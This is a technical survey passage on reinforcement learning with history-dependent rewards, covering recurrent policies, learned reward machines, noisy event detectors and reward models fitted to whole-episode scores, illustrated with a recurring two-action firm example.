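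Hausknecht and Stone compared training on whole episodes, carrying the hidden state forward, with training on random segments, starting the hidden state at zero. The two methods performed similarly on a set of Atari games. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), studied stale hidden states in a much larger system and used their findings to improve its training. The resulting agent, R2D2, quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) stores a hidden state together with a burn-in history, and uses a longer burn-in and shorter training sequences than R2D2. But *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) reports that stored states did no better than starting from zero with burn-in.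 The tasks may differ in how far back the agent has to remember, which would explain the disagreement. A designer can check a given task by recomputing a few episodes from the beginning and comparing the resulting values with those used in training.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method, has a milder version of the problem. It trains several times on each batch of recent experience, so the hidden states in the batch go stale as the weights change. In the blog post *Stale hidden states in PPO-LSTM*, kandouss describes recomputing them during training as important for good performance. Pleines and colleagues tried this and found no gain worth the extra computation.

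PPO also offers a useful test. It scales each update by the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, h_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid o_t, h_t)}$$

where $o_t$ is the observation. Before the first update on a new batch, the old and new weights are identical, so the ratio should be 1 at every step. Any other value means that the training code has given the network a different input or hidden state from the one it had when it acted.

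### Padding and resets

Sequences in a batch must have the same length, so programs pad short ones with zeros and must leave this padding out of the loss. If a program pads a 10-quarter episode to match a 40-quarter one, 30 of their 80 entries are padding. Pleines and colleagues found that an agent trained with padding in the loss could still get fairly good results at balancing a pole whose velocity it could not observe. A decent score on a small test is therefore weak evidence that the code is right.

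The hidden state must also return to its initial value at the start of each episode. Otherwise, the agent's first few actions depend on the previous episode. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library triggers the reset with a flag that marks the first step of each episode. The designer can check resets by running the same episode after two different ones, with random choices switched off. The actions should be identical in both runs.

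The opposite error is to reset the hidden state too often. In SB3-Contrib's recurrent PPO, the code that runs a trained policy must pass the hidden state and the episode-start signals back to the policy at every step. Without them, the policy acts as if each step were the first. If the firm's policy had learned to use its hidden state as a clock, it would play L every quarter and earn 1, although it had averaged 4.5 in training. A large gap between training and evaluation rewards is a typical sign of this mistake.

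### From the T-maze to tuned baselines

In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker tested an LSTM on a T-shaped maze. A sign at the start of a corridor shows whether the goal is north or south of the junction at the far end, and the agent can't see the sign after it leaves the start. The agent receives a reward of 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one, so the reward for a given turn depends on what the sign showed many steps earlier.

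Bakker varied the corridor's length from 5 to 70 and trained ten agents at each length. The LSTM had only three memory cells. All ten LSTM agents succeeded at every length up to 50, and the success rate fell gradually beyond that. A table with one bit of memory, which the agent could switch on and off, and a recurrent network without gates both failed at much shorter lengths. Random noise in the corridor observations hardly affected the LSTM.

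In a second task, the agent had to balance a pole with controls that were reversed in half the episodes, and it could observe which version it had only during the first second. Two of the ten LSTM agents learned to balance the pole indefinitely in both versions, after 6.25 million steps on average. The other eight remembered the version for hundreds or thousands of steps but never reached the best performance. The network without gates failed in all ten runs.

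In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone applied an LSTM to Atari games by substituting it for one layer of a deep Q-network. They gave the network one screen at a time and backpropagated over ten steps. In a version of Pong that blanked out each screen with probability 0.5, the recurrent network scored 12.1 and the ordinary one −9.9. But the recurrent network had no systematic advantage in nine other flickering games, and in Beam Rider it scored 618 against the ordinary network's 1,686. They concluded that an LSTM was a workable alternative to giving the network a stack of recent screens, but not generally a better one. A stack of ten screens already contains everything that ten steps of backpropagation can connect.

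Other researchers later reported poor results from recurrent policies, often when using them as baselines for a more specialised method. Ni and colleagues suspected that the implementations were at fault. They tuned their own recurrent agents and compared them with specialised methods on 21 environments from earlier papers. The recurrent agents did at least as well on 18 of the 21.

| Change to the agent | Task | Return before | Return after |
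|---|---|---|---|
| Different learning algorithm (TD3 to SAC) | Four-legged robot, velocities hidden | 311 | 2,124 |
| Context shortened from 64 to 5 steps | Walking robot, positions hidden | 121 | 264 |
| Context lengthened from 64 to 400 steps | Running robot, target speed hidden | −85 | −75 |

The table shows some of the largest effects Ni and colleagues found from a single change. The learning algorithm could matter far more than the type of memory, and an LSTM usually performed about the same as a GRU, a simpler gated network. A longer context helped in one task and hurt in another, so they recommend starting with a medium length, such as 64 steps, and tuning from there. Their own tuning weakens the comparison, because they selected the best of many designs for each set of tasks.

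Two of their tasks had history-dependent rewards. One was a catching game with delayed rewards, and in the other the agent had to collect a key that it would need much later to open a door. They trained the LSTM agent on whole episodes, and it solved both tasks with about 100 times fewer samples than a specialised method. That method was also recurrent, and they tested no memoryless agent on these tasks, so the gain shows the value of a good algorithm and careful tuning rather than of memory.

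Since then, researchers have also worked on processing long sequences more efficiently. An LSTM has to process steps one after another, because each update needs the result of the previous one. Morad and colleagues use networks whose updates can be grouped in any way, which allows a long sequence to be processed in parallel. They join whole episodes end to end and build a reset into the update at each boundary, so they don't need to split episodes into segments or pad them.

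### Training the memory for reward alone

An LSTM policy trained by policy gradients learns what to remember and how to act at the same time. Another approach first trains the memory to predict what will happen, then trains a policy that uses it. Prediction provides a learning signal at every step, even when rewards are rare. But the memory can store details that don't matter for reward and leave out details that do. In the firm, the next observation is always the same, so the memory would learn nothing unless it was also trained to predict rewards.

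Kar and colleagues train both parts for reward with a method called the Agent State-Markov Policy Gradient (ASMPG). The agent state $z_t$ takes one of a small number of values. At each step, the agent draws a new value from a learned memory rule $\nu_\theta(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ and then an action from a policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid z_t)$. For the firm, two values would do, one for each level of last quarter's profit. For an episode of $T$ steps without discounting, the gradient theorem is

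$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \nu_\theta(z_t \mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid z_t)\Big)\right]$$

This is the REINFORCE formula with one extra term, which treats the choice of what to remember like another action. If a high return follows a memory update, that update becomes more likely.

We can see from the proof why rewards may depend on the whole history. The probability of an episode is a product of the agent's probabilities, which depend on $\theta$, and the environment's, which do not. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms disappear when we differentiate. The reward function does not contain $\theta$ either, and it affects the gradient only through the rewards the agent receives. A reward of 8 therefore has the same effect whether it came from the current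 state or from something hundreds of steps ago. Rewards from before step $t$ drop out because a choice at step $t$ cannot change them.

Each term in the sum involves a single step of memory, so the program does not need to backpropagate through time and there is no truncation length. The drawback is noise, because all information about whether a memory update was useful has to come from the total reward that followed it.

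Kar and colleagues also proved a convergence guarantee for bounded rewards and sufficiently smooth policies. After $K$ episodes of length $T$ with suitable step sizes, the average squared norm of the gradient is, with high probability, at most on the order of $T^{3.5}/\sqrt{K}$. Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes, and keeping it the same when episodes are twice as long takes 128 times as many.

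A policy can be poor even when the gradient is near zero. Suppose the firm's agent sets its memory by tossing a coin every quarter and plays H with probability 0.7 regardless of its memory. Changing only the memory rule has no effect because the policy does not depend on the memory, and changing only the policy does not help because the memory contains no information and 0.7 is already the best probability without it. In long episodes, the gradient is therefore practically zero at an average reward of 3.45, although the agent could earn 4.5 by changing both parts together. The theorem does not rule out training stopping there. Kar and colleagues leave conditions for reaching the best policy to future work.

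ASMPG was tested on five tasks, with ten runs of a million steps for each method. In each task, the agent has to use the past to infer something hidden.

| Task | What the agent cannot observe | Values of the agent state |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | Its exact position | 8 |
| Hallway navigation | Its exact position | 8 |
| Medical treatment | Toxicity and resistance from earlier treatment | 3 |
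| Machine repair | Accumulated wear | 8 |
| Pole balancing | The positions of the cart and pole | 4 |

The baselines were two versions of Subramanian and colleagues' approximate information state, which learns its memory by prediction. Among the best policies from each run, ASMPG's had the highest median in all five tasks. The paper gives the results as graphs, without a table of returns. The ASMPG curves fluctuated more in the mazes.

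The experiment supports training memory for reward, but in all five tasks the hidden quantity affects what happens next in the environment, so none of them tests a history-dependent reward on its own. Kar and colleagues also did not compare ASMPG with the usual method, an LSTM policy trained for reward, so the experiment does not show whether ASMPG is better.

### Discovering what to remember

Like the firm's agent with the coin-toss memory, an LSTM can fail because memory and policy are useful only together. The T-maze shows how weak the learning signal is at the start. Let $m$ measure how well the memory at the junction matches the sign, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Let the policy turn the correct way with probability $0.5 + km$, where $k$ is how strongly it responds to the memory, up to 0.5. The expected reward at the junction is then

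$$-0.1 + 4.1\,(0.5 + km) = 1.95 + 4.1\,km$$

Improving the memory has a benefit of $4.1k$, which is zero if the policy ignores the memory, and making the policy more responsive has a benefit of $4.1m$, which is zero if the memory is empty. Random starting weights usually make both benefits slightly nonzero, but with $k = m = 0.1$ the agent turns correctly only 51% of the time. Distinguishing that reliably from chance would take about 10,000 visits to the junction.

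Rare rewards make this worse, since an agent that seldom reaches the junction gets few chances to learn what the sign means. Bakker's agents first had to learn to walk down the corridor reliably. He considered it crucial that they explore little in the corridor and a lot at the junction, so he trained a second network to predict where the value estimates would be most wrong.

Designers can make discovery easier by starting with short corridors, so that the sign and the reward are close together, and lengthening them as the agent improves. They should also train several agents from different random starting weights, because results can vary between runs. Of Bakker's ten pole-balancing runs, the best two alone would have made the method look reliable, while any one of the other eight would have suggested that an LSTM could not fully solve the task.

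## Learning an unknown reward rule from data

Sometimes the data show that rewards depend on the past, but nobody can write down the rule. The firm's owner may have inherited a bonus system without its documentation, or the rewards may come from a judge who can score an episode but can't explain the score. A recurrent policy can learn without the rule, but if a program can recover the rule, people can check it, and the agent can practise without having the judge score every episode.

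If the agent receives a reward at every step and the rule depends on a few events, a program can infer the rule as a finite-state machine. If the only labels are scores for whole episodes, or the rule depends on remembering a quantity rather than a situation, a recurrent network that predicts rewards is usually a better fit.

### Splitting states until the conflicts disappear

Hyde and Santos's program searches the recorded steps for reward conflicts. It then assigns each step a machine state so that conflicting steps get different states. Suppose the firm's first recorded episode is H, H, L, H, with rewards of 3, 3, 1 and 8.

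1. The program finds a conflict, because H earned 3 in the first two quarters and 8 in the fourth.
2. It tries a machine with two states, A and B, that starts in A. The same transition in the same machine state must always lead to the same next machine state and the same reward.
3. Among the machines that satisfy this, it picks one with the fewest rules for moving between different states. Here one rule is enough: L moves the machine from A to B. H then pays 3 in A and 8 in B.
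4. The agent learns a policy with this machine and acts until an episode contradicts it.

The machine fits all four rewards but wrongly predicts that H always earns 8 after the first L. An agent that relies on it plays L once and then H every quarter, and receives 1, 8 and 3. The machine predicted 8 for the third quarter, so the program adds this episode to its records and solves the problem again. To fit both episodes, the machine must now move from B back to A on H.

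| Machine state | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reward 3, stay in A | Reward 1, go to B |
| B | Reward 8, go to A | Not yet observed |

An episode of L, L, H fills the last cell. The reward for H is 8, so the second L must have left the machine in B. The resulting machine is correct for the profit bonus, although the program started without the information that the bonus depends on last quarter's profit.

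Hyde and Santos formulate the search as an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. For each recorded step and each pair of machine states $i$ and $j$, a variable is 1 if the machine moves from $i$ to $j$ at that step and 0 otherwise. An episode of $T$ steps therefore adds $TK^2$ variables for a machine with $K$ states. If no machine with $K$ states removes every conflict, they try $K+1$ states. To keep the problem small, they store only episodes that contradicted an earlier machine.

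In tests of the method in a grid-world office, the agent learned the best behaviour in all four tasks without a labelling function to mark which places mattered. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Task | Machine states | Episodes stored | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take coffee to the office | 2 | 4 | 0.1 seconds |
| Take mail to the office | 2 | 8 | 0.6 seconds |
| Take both to the office | 3.2 | 39 | 70 minutes |
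| Visit four rooms in order | 4 | 44 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

In the third task, some runs found only one order for collecting the coffee and the mail, which was enough to earn the reward and needed fewer states.

Rewards along the way make the search much easier. In another task, the agent cooks, eats and leaves, and a second turn of cooking adds a penalty but improves the meal. When each of these steps had its own reward, the program needed about 6 episodes and 4 seconds. When the agent received the same total only on leaving, it needed about 22 episodes and 18 minutes. In a harder version that included washing up, the program took about 2.5 minutes with separate rewards and found no stable solution in over 27 hours without them. The program can use the early rewards to tell where the machine should split. The finished machine still takes only states and actions as input, so the agent doesn't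 need rewards after deployment.

To speed up their experiments, Hyde and Santos assumed that the machine never returns to a state it has left. This assumption suits their tasks but not the firm, where every further L followed by H would need two new states if the machine could not return to A. The method also requires discrete states and deterministic rewards. If a reward were partly random, the program would treat the noise as conflicts and keep adding states to explain it.

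### Learning a machine by experiment

The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, chooses which histories to test instead of waiting for conflicts. It treats two histories as the same machine state until it finds a continuation that gives them different results. For the firm, it can build this table:

| Quarters so far | Reward if H comes next | Reward if L comes next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
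| H | 3 | 1 |
| L | 8 | 1 |
| L, H | 3 | 1 |
| L, L | 8 | 1 |

The table has only two different rows, so the machine needs two states. L* fills in each cell with a membership query, which is a request for the result of one sequence. Once the table is complete, L* proposes a machine and makes an equivalence query, which is a request to confirm the machine or give a sequence that it gets wrong. No teacher can answer an equivalence query for an unknown reward, so in practice the agent uses the machine to choose actions and treats any unexpected reward as a counterexample.

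Gaon and Brafman combined L* with Q-learning and with R-max. Each automaton they learn accepts the histories that earn a particular reward, rather than outputting rewards itself, so the agent needs one automaton per type of reward and must be able to tell the types apart. They proved that the L* version converges to the best policy if a finite automaton can represent the reward rule, the underlying learning algorithm converges and the agent keeps trying every action. The proof relies on the agent eventually producing any sequence that L* needs. Their program stopped trying after a fixed number of attempts and recorded the sequence as unrewarded, so the guarantee does not cover it.

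They also tried EDSM, which learns from the histories the agent happens to produce. It arranges them in a tree and merges branches that the data do not distinguish. Merging lets the automaton generalise to new histories, but a wrong merge early on can make later merges wrong too.

The better method depended on how easily the agent could produce a chosen sequence. In one test, the agent chose among several levers and earned a reward for pulling lever 1 four times in a row and then lever 3. It could produce any sequence at will, and L* did much better than EDSM. Ordinary Q-learning and R-max earned nothing because their final policies always pulled the same lever. In the other test, a robot on a 5×5 grid earned a reward for picking fruit only after cleaning up all the stains, and its moves went in the intended direction only 60% of the time. The robot rarely produced the sequences L* needed,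 so L* with R-max made little progress, while EDSM came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps. R-max needed about 2 million steps when it was given the correct automaton from the start.

But when the robot was rewarded for picking fruit straight after two moves to the right, L* found the best policy and EDSM got stuck. With both rewards in the same task, neither method found the best policy. Gaon and Brafman suggest that an agent that has found one reward keeps repeating the same route, so its data contain little information about the other. Exploration therefore has to cover different sequences of actions, not just different actions in each state.

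Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, used L* to learn machines that output the rewards themselves, so one machine can cover every type of reward. Their agent knows the environment's transition probabilities, has a labelling function and can return to the start at any time. In a treasure-hunting grid where moves failed 5%, 15% or 25% of the time, it learned the correct machine in every trial, with an average of 244 to 341 attempts at membership queries.

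Since the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can plan how to produce a sequence. Rens, Raskin and colleagues compute the strategy that takes the fewest steps on average, including restarts (*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, 2020). If each attempt succeeds with probability $\alpha$, the agent observes the sequence within $n$ attempts with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^n$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it takes 44 attempts to reach a 99% probability.

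They also proved that an agent that follows the best strategy for its current machine will, with probability 1, either earn the long-run average that the machine predicts or find a counterexample. This result still allows the agent to keep a wrong machine if it never takes the actions that would reveal the error. Suppose the firm's agent had a machine with one state in which H always yields 3. It would play H every quarter, earn 3 as predicted and never find a counterexample.

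Rens and colleagues close part of this gap by asking an expert for an average reward that the agent can certainly achieve. If the owner knows that the firm's agent can average 4, a machine that predicts at most 3 must be wrong. The agent then acts at random until it finds a counterexample, such as an H that gives a reward of 8. They proved that the agent eventually learns a machine whose predicted value is at least the expert's figure. But if that figure is higher than the agent can achieve, the agent will keep exploring forever.

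In the three test domains, the L* agent needed between 835 and 6,060 membership queries on average. It earned far more reward than a deep Q-network that received counts of its past observations but not their order. The comparison was weak because the rewards depended on order and only the L* agent knew the transition probabilities.

### Machines without a labelling function

L* needs a short list of events to build sequences from, and the method of Hyde and Santos needs exact repeats of the same transition, so neither works directly when the state consists of continuous measurements. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) instead build conditions on the raw state into the machine, such as "$x$ is at least 2 and less than 3". The designer can supply either these conditions or only a template, such as "$x$ is at least $b_1$ and less than $b_2$", and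 let the program find $b_1$ and $b_2$.

The program starts with a one-state machine. Whenever the machine's reward differs from the real one, the program stores the episode and looks for the smallest machine that explains all stored episodes. A solver for logical and arithmetic constraints chooses the transitions, the rewards and the boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$ together. If no stored episode shows what should happen in some part of the state space, the new machine stays in its current state there and gives zero reward. The agent then starts learning again with the new machine.

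One of Krug and Neider's examples is an office where the agent earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching three places in the right order. They report that their agents did as well as agents with existing reward machines and a labelling function, and better than standard reinforcement learning. If the designer supplies suitable conditions and the agent observes every possible sequence infinitely often, the learned machine eventually agrees with the true one. An agent that has a correct machine and stores its values in a table also converges to the best policy. Krug and Neider offer no such guarantee for agents that use neural networks.

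These machines would need changes to suit the firm. They read only the environment's state, which never changes for the firm, so the designer would have to add the latest profit to the state. That would be enough if profits were always 1 or 3, but not if they could be any sum of money. Each condition also has a single fixed reward, whereas the firm's reward would vary with profit.

### Detectors that make mistakes

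A labelling function may also be available but make errors. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a good detector's positive readings may be weak evidence when the event is rare. In its example, two cells of a 108-cell grid contain coffee machines. A sensor detects a coffee machine 99% of the time when one is present and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when none is. Over 10,800 visits spread evenly across the grid, the sensor would fire correctly 198 times and falsely 106 times, so the probability that the agent has found coffee when the sensor fires is only about 65%.

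A learner that insists on explaining every recorded episode would build these false alarms into its machine. Parac and colleagues instead draw several possible sequences of events from the probabilities for each episode. They then look for the machine with the lowest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{length of the machine's rules} + \text{penalties for unexplained examples}$$

If a rule of length 2 would explain only one more example, and that example has a penalty of 1, the program leaves the rule out. Sequences that rarely appear in the samples have low penalties, so the program can ignore most false alarms.

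A rare but genuine sequence can look like noise. This risk grows as the agent improves, because it repeats the same route and produces few examples of failure or of other routes to success. The program therefore generates extra examples from its current machine to keep earlier knowledge in the data. While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state, and the program learns a new machine when an episode ends in a way the current one did not predict.

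Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with hand-written machines, in grids and in continuous environments. The method assumes that the agent receives error-free signals of when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. It also assumes that a detector's reading means the same thing everywhere. A camera that always misidentifies one cupboard as a coffee machine would break this assumption, and more data from the same camera would not correct the error.

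### Learning from scores for whole episodes

Early and colleagues consider a judge who watches an entire episode and gives it one score. A network then has to work out a reward for each step and what to remember between steps. For episode $i$ with score $G_i$, training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big( G_i - \sum_t \hat R(s_{i,t},\, a_{i,t},\, \hat m_{i,t+1}) \Big)^2$$

Here $\hat R$ is the predicted reward and $\hat m$ is the learned memory, which the network updates at each step.

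The firm example shows why the memory is necessary even though the labels are only totals. If an episode has four quarters and one of them is L, the total reward is 15 when L comes in any of the first three quarters and 10 when it comes last. A Markov model adds up the same four numbers whatever the order, so it predicts the same total for all four orders. If the orders are equally common, its best prediction is 13.75, which is wrong for all of them.

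Early and colleagues compared a Markov network with three LSTM models. The first predicts the total reward so far from its hidden state and takes the change in this prediction as the reward for the step. The second predicts each step's reward directly and adds up the predictions. The third does the same, but its reward-predicting network receives the latest state and action as well as the hidden state, so the LSTM only has to store information about the past.

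They used the Timer, Key and Charger tasks and a fourth called Moving, in which the treasure zone slides left and right and the agent observes only its own position. For each task, they collected 5,000 episodes of random actions, chosen to cover a wide range of outcomes. The published version of the study added a Lunar Lander task in which the craft has to spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off again and hover. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting the total reward for episodes the models had not trained on.

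| Task | Markov model | LSTM with direct access to state and action |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 | 0.605 |
| Moving | 22.24 | 5.307 |
| Key | 7.764 | 0.391 |
| Charger | 7.783 | 0.125 |
| Lunar Lander (rescaled) | 2.297 | 0.501 |

On Charger, a squared error of 0.125 means predictions were typically off by about 0.35, compared with about 2.8 for the Markov model. The best possible total in this task was 44.2. The Lunar Lander figures are less reliable because they average only the best five of ten models.

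A model can predict totals well and still get the rewards for individual steps wrong. The LSTM that predicts the total so far had the lowest error in totals on Key and Lunar Lander. But on Timer, where true rewards never exceed 1 in magnitude, its mean squared error for single steps was 101.8, compared with 0.073 for the LSTM in the table. An agent learns from rewards for single steps, so a designer should check them separately when some true rewards are available.

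Early and colleagues then tested whether agents could learn from these models. The LSTM supplied the reward at each step, and its hidden state became part of what the agent observed, serving as memory. They compared these agents with two groups that received the true rewards, one with the true memory variable and one with no memory. They scored all the agents by the true rewards.

Agents without memory did poorly, even though their rewards were correct. Agents with the best LSTM model did nearly as well as agents with the true memory, and better on Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, they earned a total of about 200 from hovering, while agents with the other two LSTM models almost never learned to hover. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier to use than a raw step count, and that some errors in the predicted rewards may have helped the agents learn.

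### When people give the scores

All the scores in this study came from programs with known rules. To imitate human mistakes, Early and colleagues swapped the scores of some episodes. In nearly all cases, they had to swap at least 30% of the scores before the best LSTM did as badly as the Markov model did with correct scores. Unlike random swaps, people's errors can depend on earlier episodes. A judge may become stricter during the day or compare each episode with the one before, and these models can't track such changes because they reset their memory at the start of every episode. The researchers also knew that two numbers were enough memory for each task, but nobody knows in advance how much memory is enough to model a human judge.

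Learning a judge's rule also raises the question of whether the agent should maximise the ratings it predicts. Suppose a customer rates a four-day holiday by averaging the best day and the last day, as the peak-end rule suggests. A holiday with enjoyment of 6 every day gets a rating of 6, while one with daily enjoyment of 3, 3, 3 and 9 gets a rating of 9. An agent that maximises ratings will choose the second holiday, although the customer's total enjoyment is 18 instead of 24.

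Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should follow such a bias or correct for it, but argue that the reward model has to include it either way. A designer who treated each rating as a sum of daily enjoyment would misinterpret the data. If the model represents the bias separately, the designer can choose whether the agent should maximise the rating or the daily enjoyment. But ratings alone may not reveal daily enjoyment, so the designer might also have to ask customers how they feel during the holiday.

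### Signs of a wrong rule

The clearest sign that a learned machine is wrong is a new conflict between predicted and real rewards. One conflict is normal early on, but a machine that gains states with every batch of data probably has the wrong form. The reward may be random, or it may depend on a quantity that no small machine can store. In Gaon and Brafman's grid, L* produced a large automaton fitted to one particular map.

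Testing on held-out data can reveal errors before the agent acts on them. The designer should hold out whole episodes, since steps from the same episode share a history, and should include some with unusual orders of events. The firm's first machine fits H, H, L, H perfectly but fails on L, H, H. The designer would miss this error if every L in the test set came in the second-to-last quarter.

An agent can also find errors that a test set misses, because it looks for high predicted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, playing L once and then H forever is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 80 = 73$ according to the firm's first machine. This policy actually earns 32.5, and the best possible return is about 43. If the agent keeps receiving real rewards, it discovers the mistake in the third quarter, but if it trains only on the learned rule, its predicted return stays at 73.

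Early and colleagues found an error of this kind in their best model for the Key task. When an agent waited in the treasure zone without the key, the model's memory slowly drifted until the model predicted rewards as if the agent had the key. Few training episodes had included a long wait without the key, so the error had little effect on the average test score. An agent trained on this model could learn to skip the key and wait in the treasure zone. To catch this, the designer can have the judge score some of the trained agent's episodes, compare those scores with the model's predictions and retrain the model on the episodes where the two differ.

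## Choosing between explicit memory and an LSTM

A designer who knows the reward rule can either compute the memory variable and show it to the agent, or train an LSTM to learn the same information from the history. Computing the variable gives the agent less to learn. Experiments mostly support computing it when the memory is small, but hardly any of them use a reward like the firm's bonus, so the evidence is indirect.

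### Learned machines against LSTMs

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) made the most direct of the older comparisons in *Learning Reward Machines*. They built three tasks in which a hallway connects three rooms and the agent sees only the room it is in.

- In the cookie task, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms. The agent earns 1 for each cookie it eats.
- In the symbol task, a symbol in one room, sometimes with an arrow, shows which symbol the agent should go to in the other rooms. It earns 1 for the right one and −1 for a wrong one.
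- In the two-keys task, the agent earns 1 for reaching coffee behind two locked doors. Each door needs its own key, and the agent can carry only one key at a time.

A machine that merely reproduces the reward would not help in the cookie task. One state is enough to pay 1 for every cookie, but a machine with one state cannot record that the agent has just found the blue room empty. The researchers therefore looked for a machine that predicts which events can come next. Their program receives a labelling function and recorded episodes, and minimises

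$$\text{cost} = \sum_t \log \left| N(u_t, \sigma_t) \right|$$

Here $u_t$ is the machine state and $\sigma_t$ is the latest set of events. $N(u,\sigma)$ contains every set of events that came next anywhere in the data when the machine was in state $u$ and the latest events were $\sigma$. Suppose the agent is in the hallway. Without memory, there are five possibilities for what comes next: the agent may enter the orange room, or the blue or green room with or without a cookie. If the machine has recorded that the cookie is in the green room, only three remain, and $\log|N(u_t,\sigma_t)|$ for that step falls from $\log 5$ to $\log 3$.

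The agent first acts at random for 200,000 steps to collect data. The program then starts from a random machine and repeatedly makes whichever change to a single transition lowers the objective most. When no change helps, it starts again from another random machine. If an event later occurs that is impossible under the current machine, the program searches again. If it finds a better machine, the agent learns a new policy from scratch.

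Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if its state and the current observation predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. The best policy that uses a perfect machine is also the best policy overall. With unlimited, varied data, a perfect machine within the size limit gets the best possible score in the search, but an imperfect machine may get the same score. In one of their examples, a button switches off an invisible force that pulls the agent downwards. The button changes how often moves succeed but not which events can happen, so the search may miss the button's effect.

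The search would also fail in the firm example. If the events are H and L, either one can come next at any time, so every machine gets the same score, including the one that tracks last quarter's profit. A search for reward conflicts suits this example better.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared their agents with three policy-gradient methods, A3C, ACER and PPO, each with an LSTM. They also tested DDQN, a version of the deep Q-network, with the last ten observations as input. The agents with learned machines reached the best possible performance in the cookie task and came close to it in the symbol task. In the two-keys task, agents that learned separate values for each machine state did much better than agents that used the machine state as an ordinary input. All the baselines beat random behaviour, but none made much progress on any task.

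In some ways the test favoured the baselines. They also received the labelling function's output, and ten observations cover a direct walk between any two rooms. The researchers ran each LSTM method at least 30 times per task with different network sizes and learning rates. They plotted the best result at each point in training for these methods, but the median of 30 runs for their own agents.

The tasks, however, suited a machine, because a memory of a few discrete situations was enough and the designers had supplied detectors for the events that mattered. The learning algorithms also differed, since the agents with machines used deep Q-learning and none of the LSTM baselines did. In later experiments by Ni and colleagues, changing only the algorithm raised one recurrent agent's return almost sevenfold. The 2021 result is good evidence that a small machine can be much easier to learn than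 an LSTM's memory, but the algorithms may account for much of the gap.

### Does the reward train the memory?

An LSTM agent can fail because its memory is poor or because it never reaches the situations where memory helps. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, varied both memory and exploration. They trained six architectures with PPO, with and without an exploration bonus, which is an extra reward for observations unlike those earlier in the episode. Besides the LSTM and GRU, they used RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, which are recurrent relatives of the transformer, and Mamba-2, a state-space model. State-space models are recurrent networks whose simple, mostly linear updates allow fast training on long sequences. The sixth architecture had no memory.

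In the path task, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same until the episode ends. In the cue task, the agent sees an object near the start and must choose the matching object at a distant junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. In the sequence task, it sees ten symbols and must repeat them in reverse order. The table gives average success rates over ten runs, first without and then with one of the two exploration bonuses tested.

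| Architecture | Path | Path, with a penalty for wrong steps | Cue | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 14% → 17% | 0% → 17% | 50% → 98% | 91% → 93% |
| GRU | 14% → 18% | 0% → 17% | 50% → 92% | 90% → 90% |
| RetNet | 16% → 56% | 0% → 55% | 49% → 91% | 0% → 0% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% → 63% | 0% → 58% | 76% → 97% | 33% → 31% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% → 34% | 0% → 31% | 86% → 76% | 1% → 1% |
| No memory | 6% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 35% → 50% | 0% → 0% |

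No architecture was best on every task. RetNet did far better than the LSTM on the path task once it explored enough, but the LSTM learned the sequence task and RetNet and Mamba-2 did not. On the cue task, the exploration bonus raised the LSTM from chance to near-perfect success, so its memory capacity had not been the problem.

The penalty for a wrong step on the path was only 1/128, but without an exploration bonus, agents with every architecture stopped taking risks and stayed on squares they knew to be safe. In the runs the researchers examined closely, these agents never reached the goal in 20 million steps. With the bonus, GatedDeltaNet agents made about seven wrong steps per episode, which reduced their reward by about 0.05 in total, and they earned the reward of 1 in more than half of their episodes. The firm's agent could get stuck on H in a similar way, since playing L immediately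 reduces its reward by 2.

Malegaonkar and colleagues explain much of the pattern by asking whether a reward machine could reproduce the reward without the memory that the task requires. In the path task, a machine with one state can do so, because the agent earns 1 for reaching a visible goal and nothing otherwise. The reward therefore gives no direct signal about remembering the path. In the sequence task, any machine that reproduces the reward must store the symbols.

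They tested this explanation by changing only the reward on the path task. When the agent earned 0.1 for each new step of progress along the path, RetNet succeeded in 75% of episodes without an exploration bonus, up from 16%. When it instead earned tiny rewards for revisiting squares, every architecture with memory fell to between 2% and 7%. Frequent rewards therefore helped only when they depended on what the agent had to remember. The LSTM still had difficulty with this task, reaching only 26% even with rewards for progress.

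By the same reasoning, the firm's bonus should be fairly easy for an LSTM. Any machine that reproduces the bonus must track last quarter's profit, which takes the LSTM only one bit, whereas the ten symbols, drawn from an alphabet of four, can form about a million sequences. The agent still has to play L often enough to learn what follows it.

Learning to use a memory was a separate problem from forming one. On the cue task without an exploration bonus, agents with an LSTM or GRU succeeded no more often than chance, although a simple classifier could usually read the cue from the networks' hidden states. The classifier could also read it from the hidden states of untrained networks. Malegaonkar and colleagues examined only two runs per combination in this part of the study, so the result is tentative.

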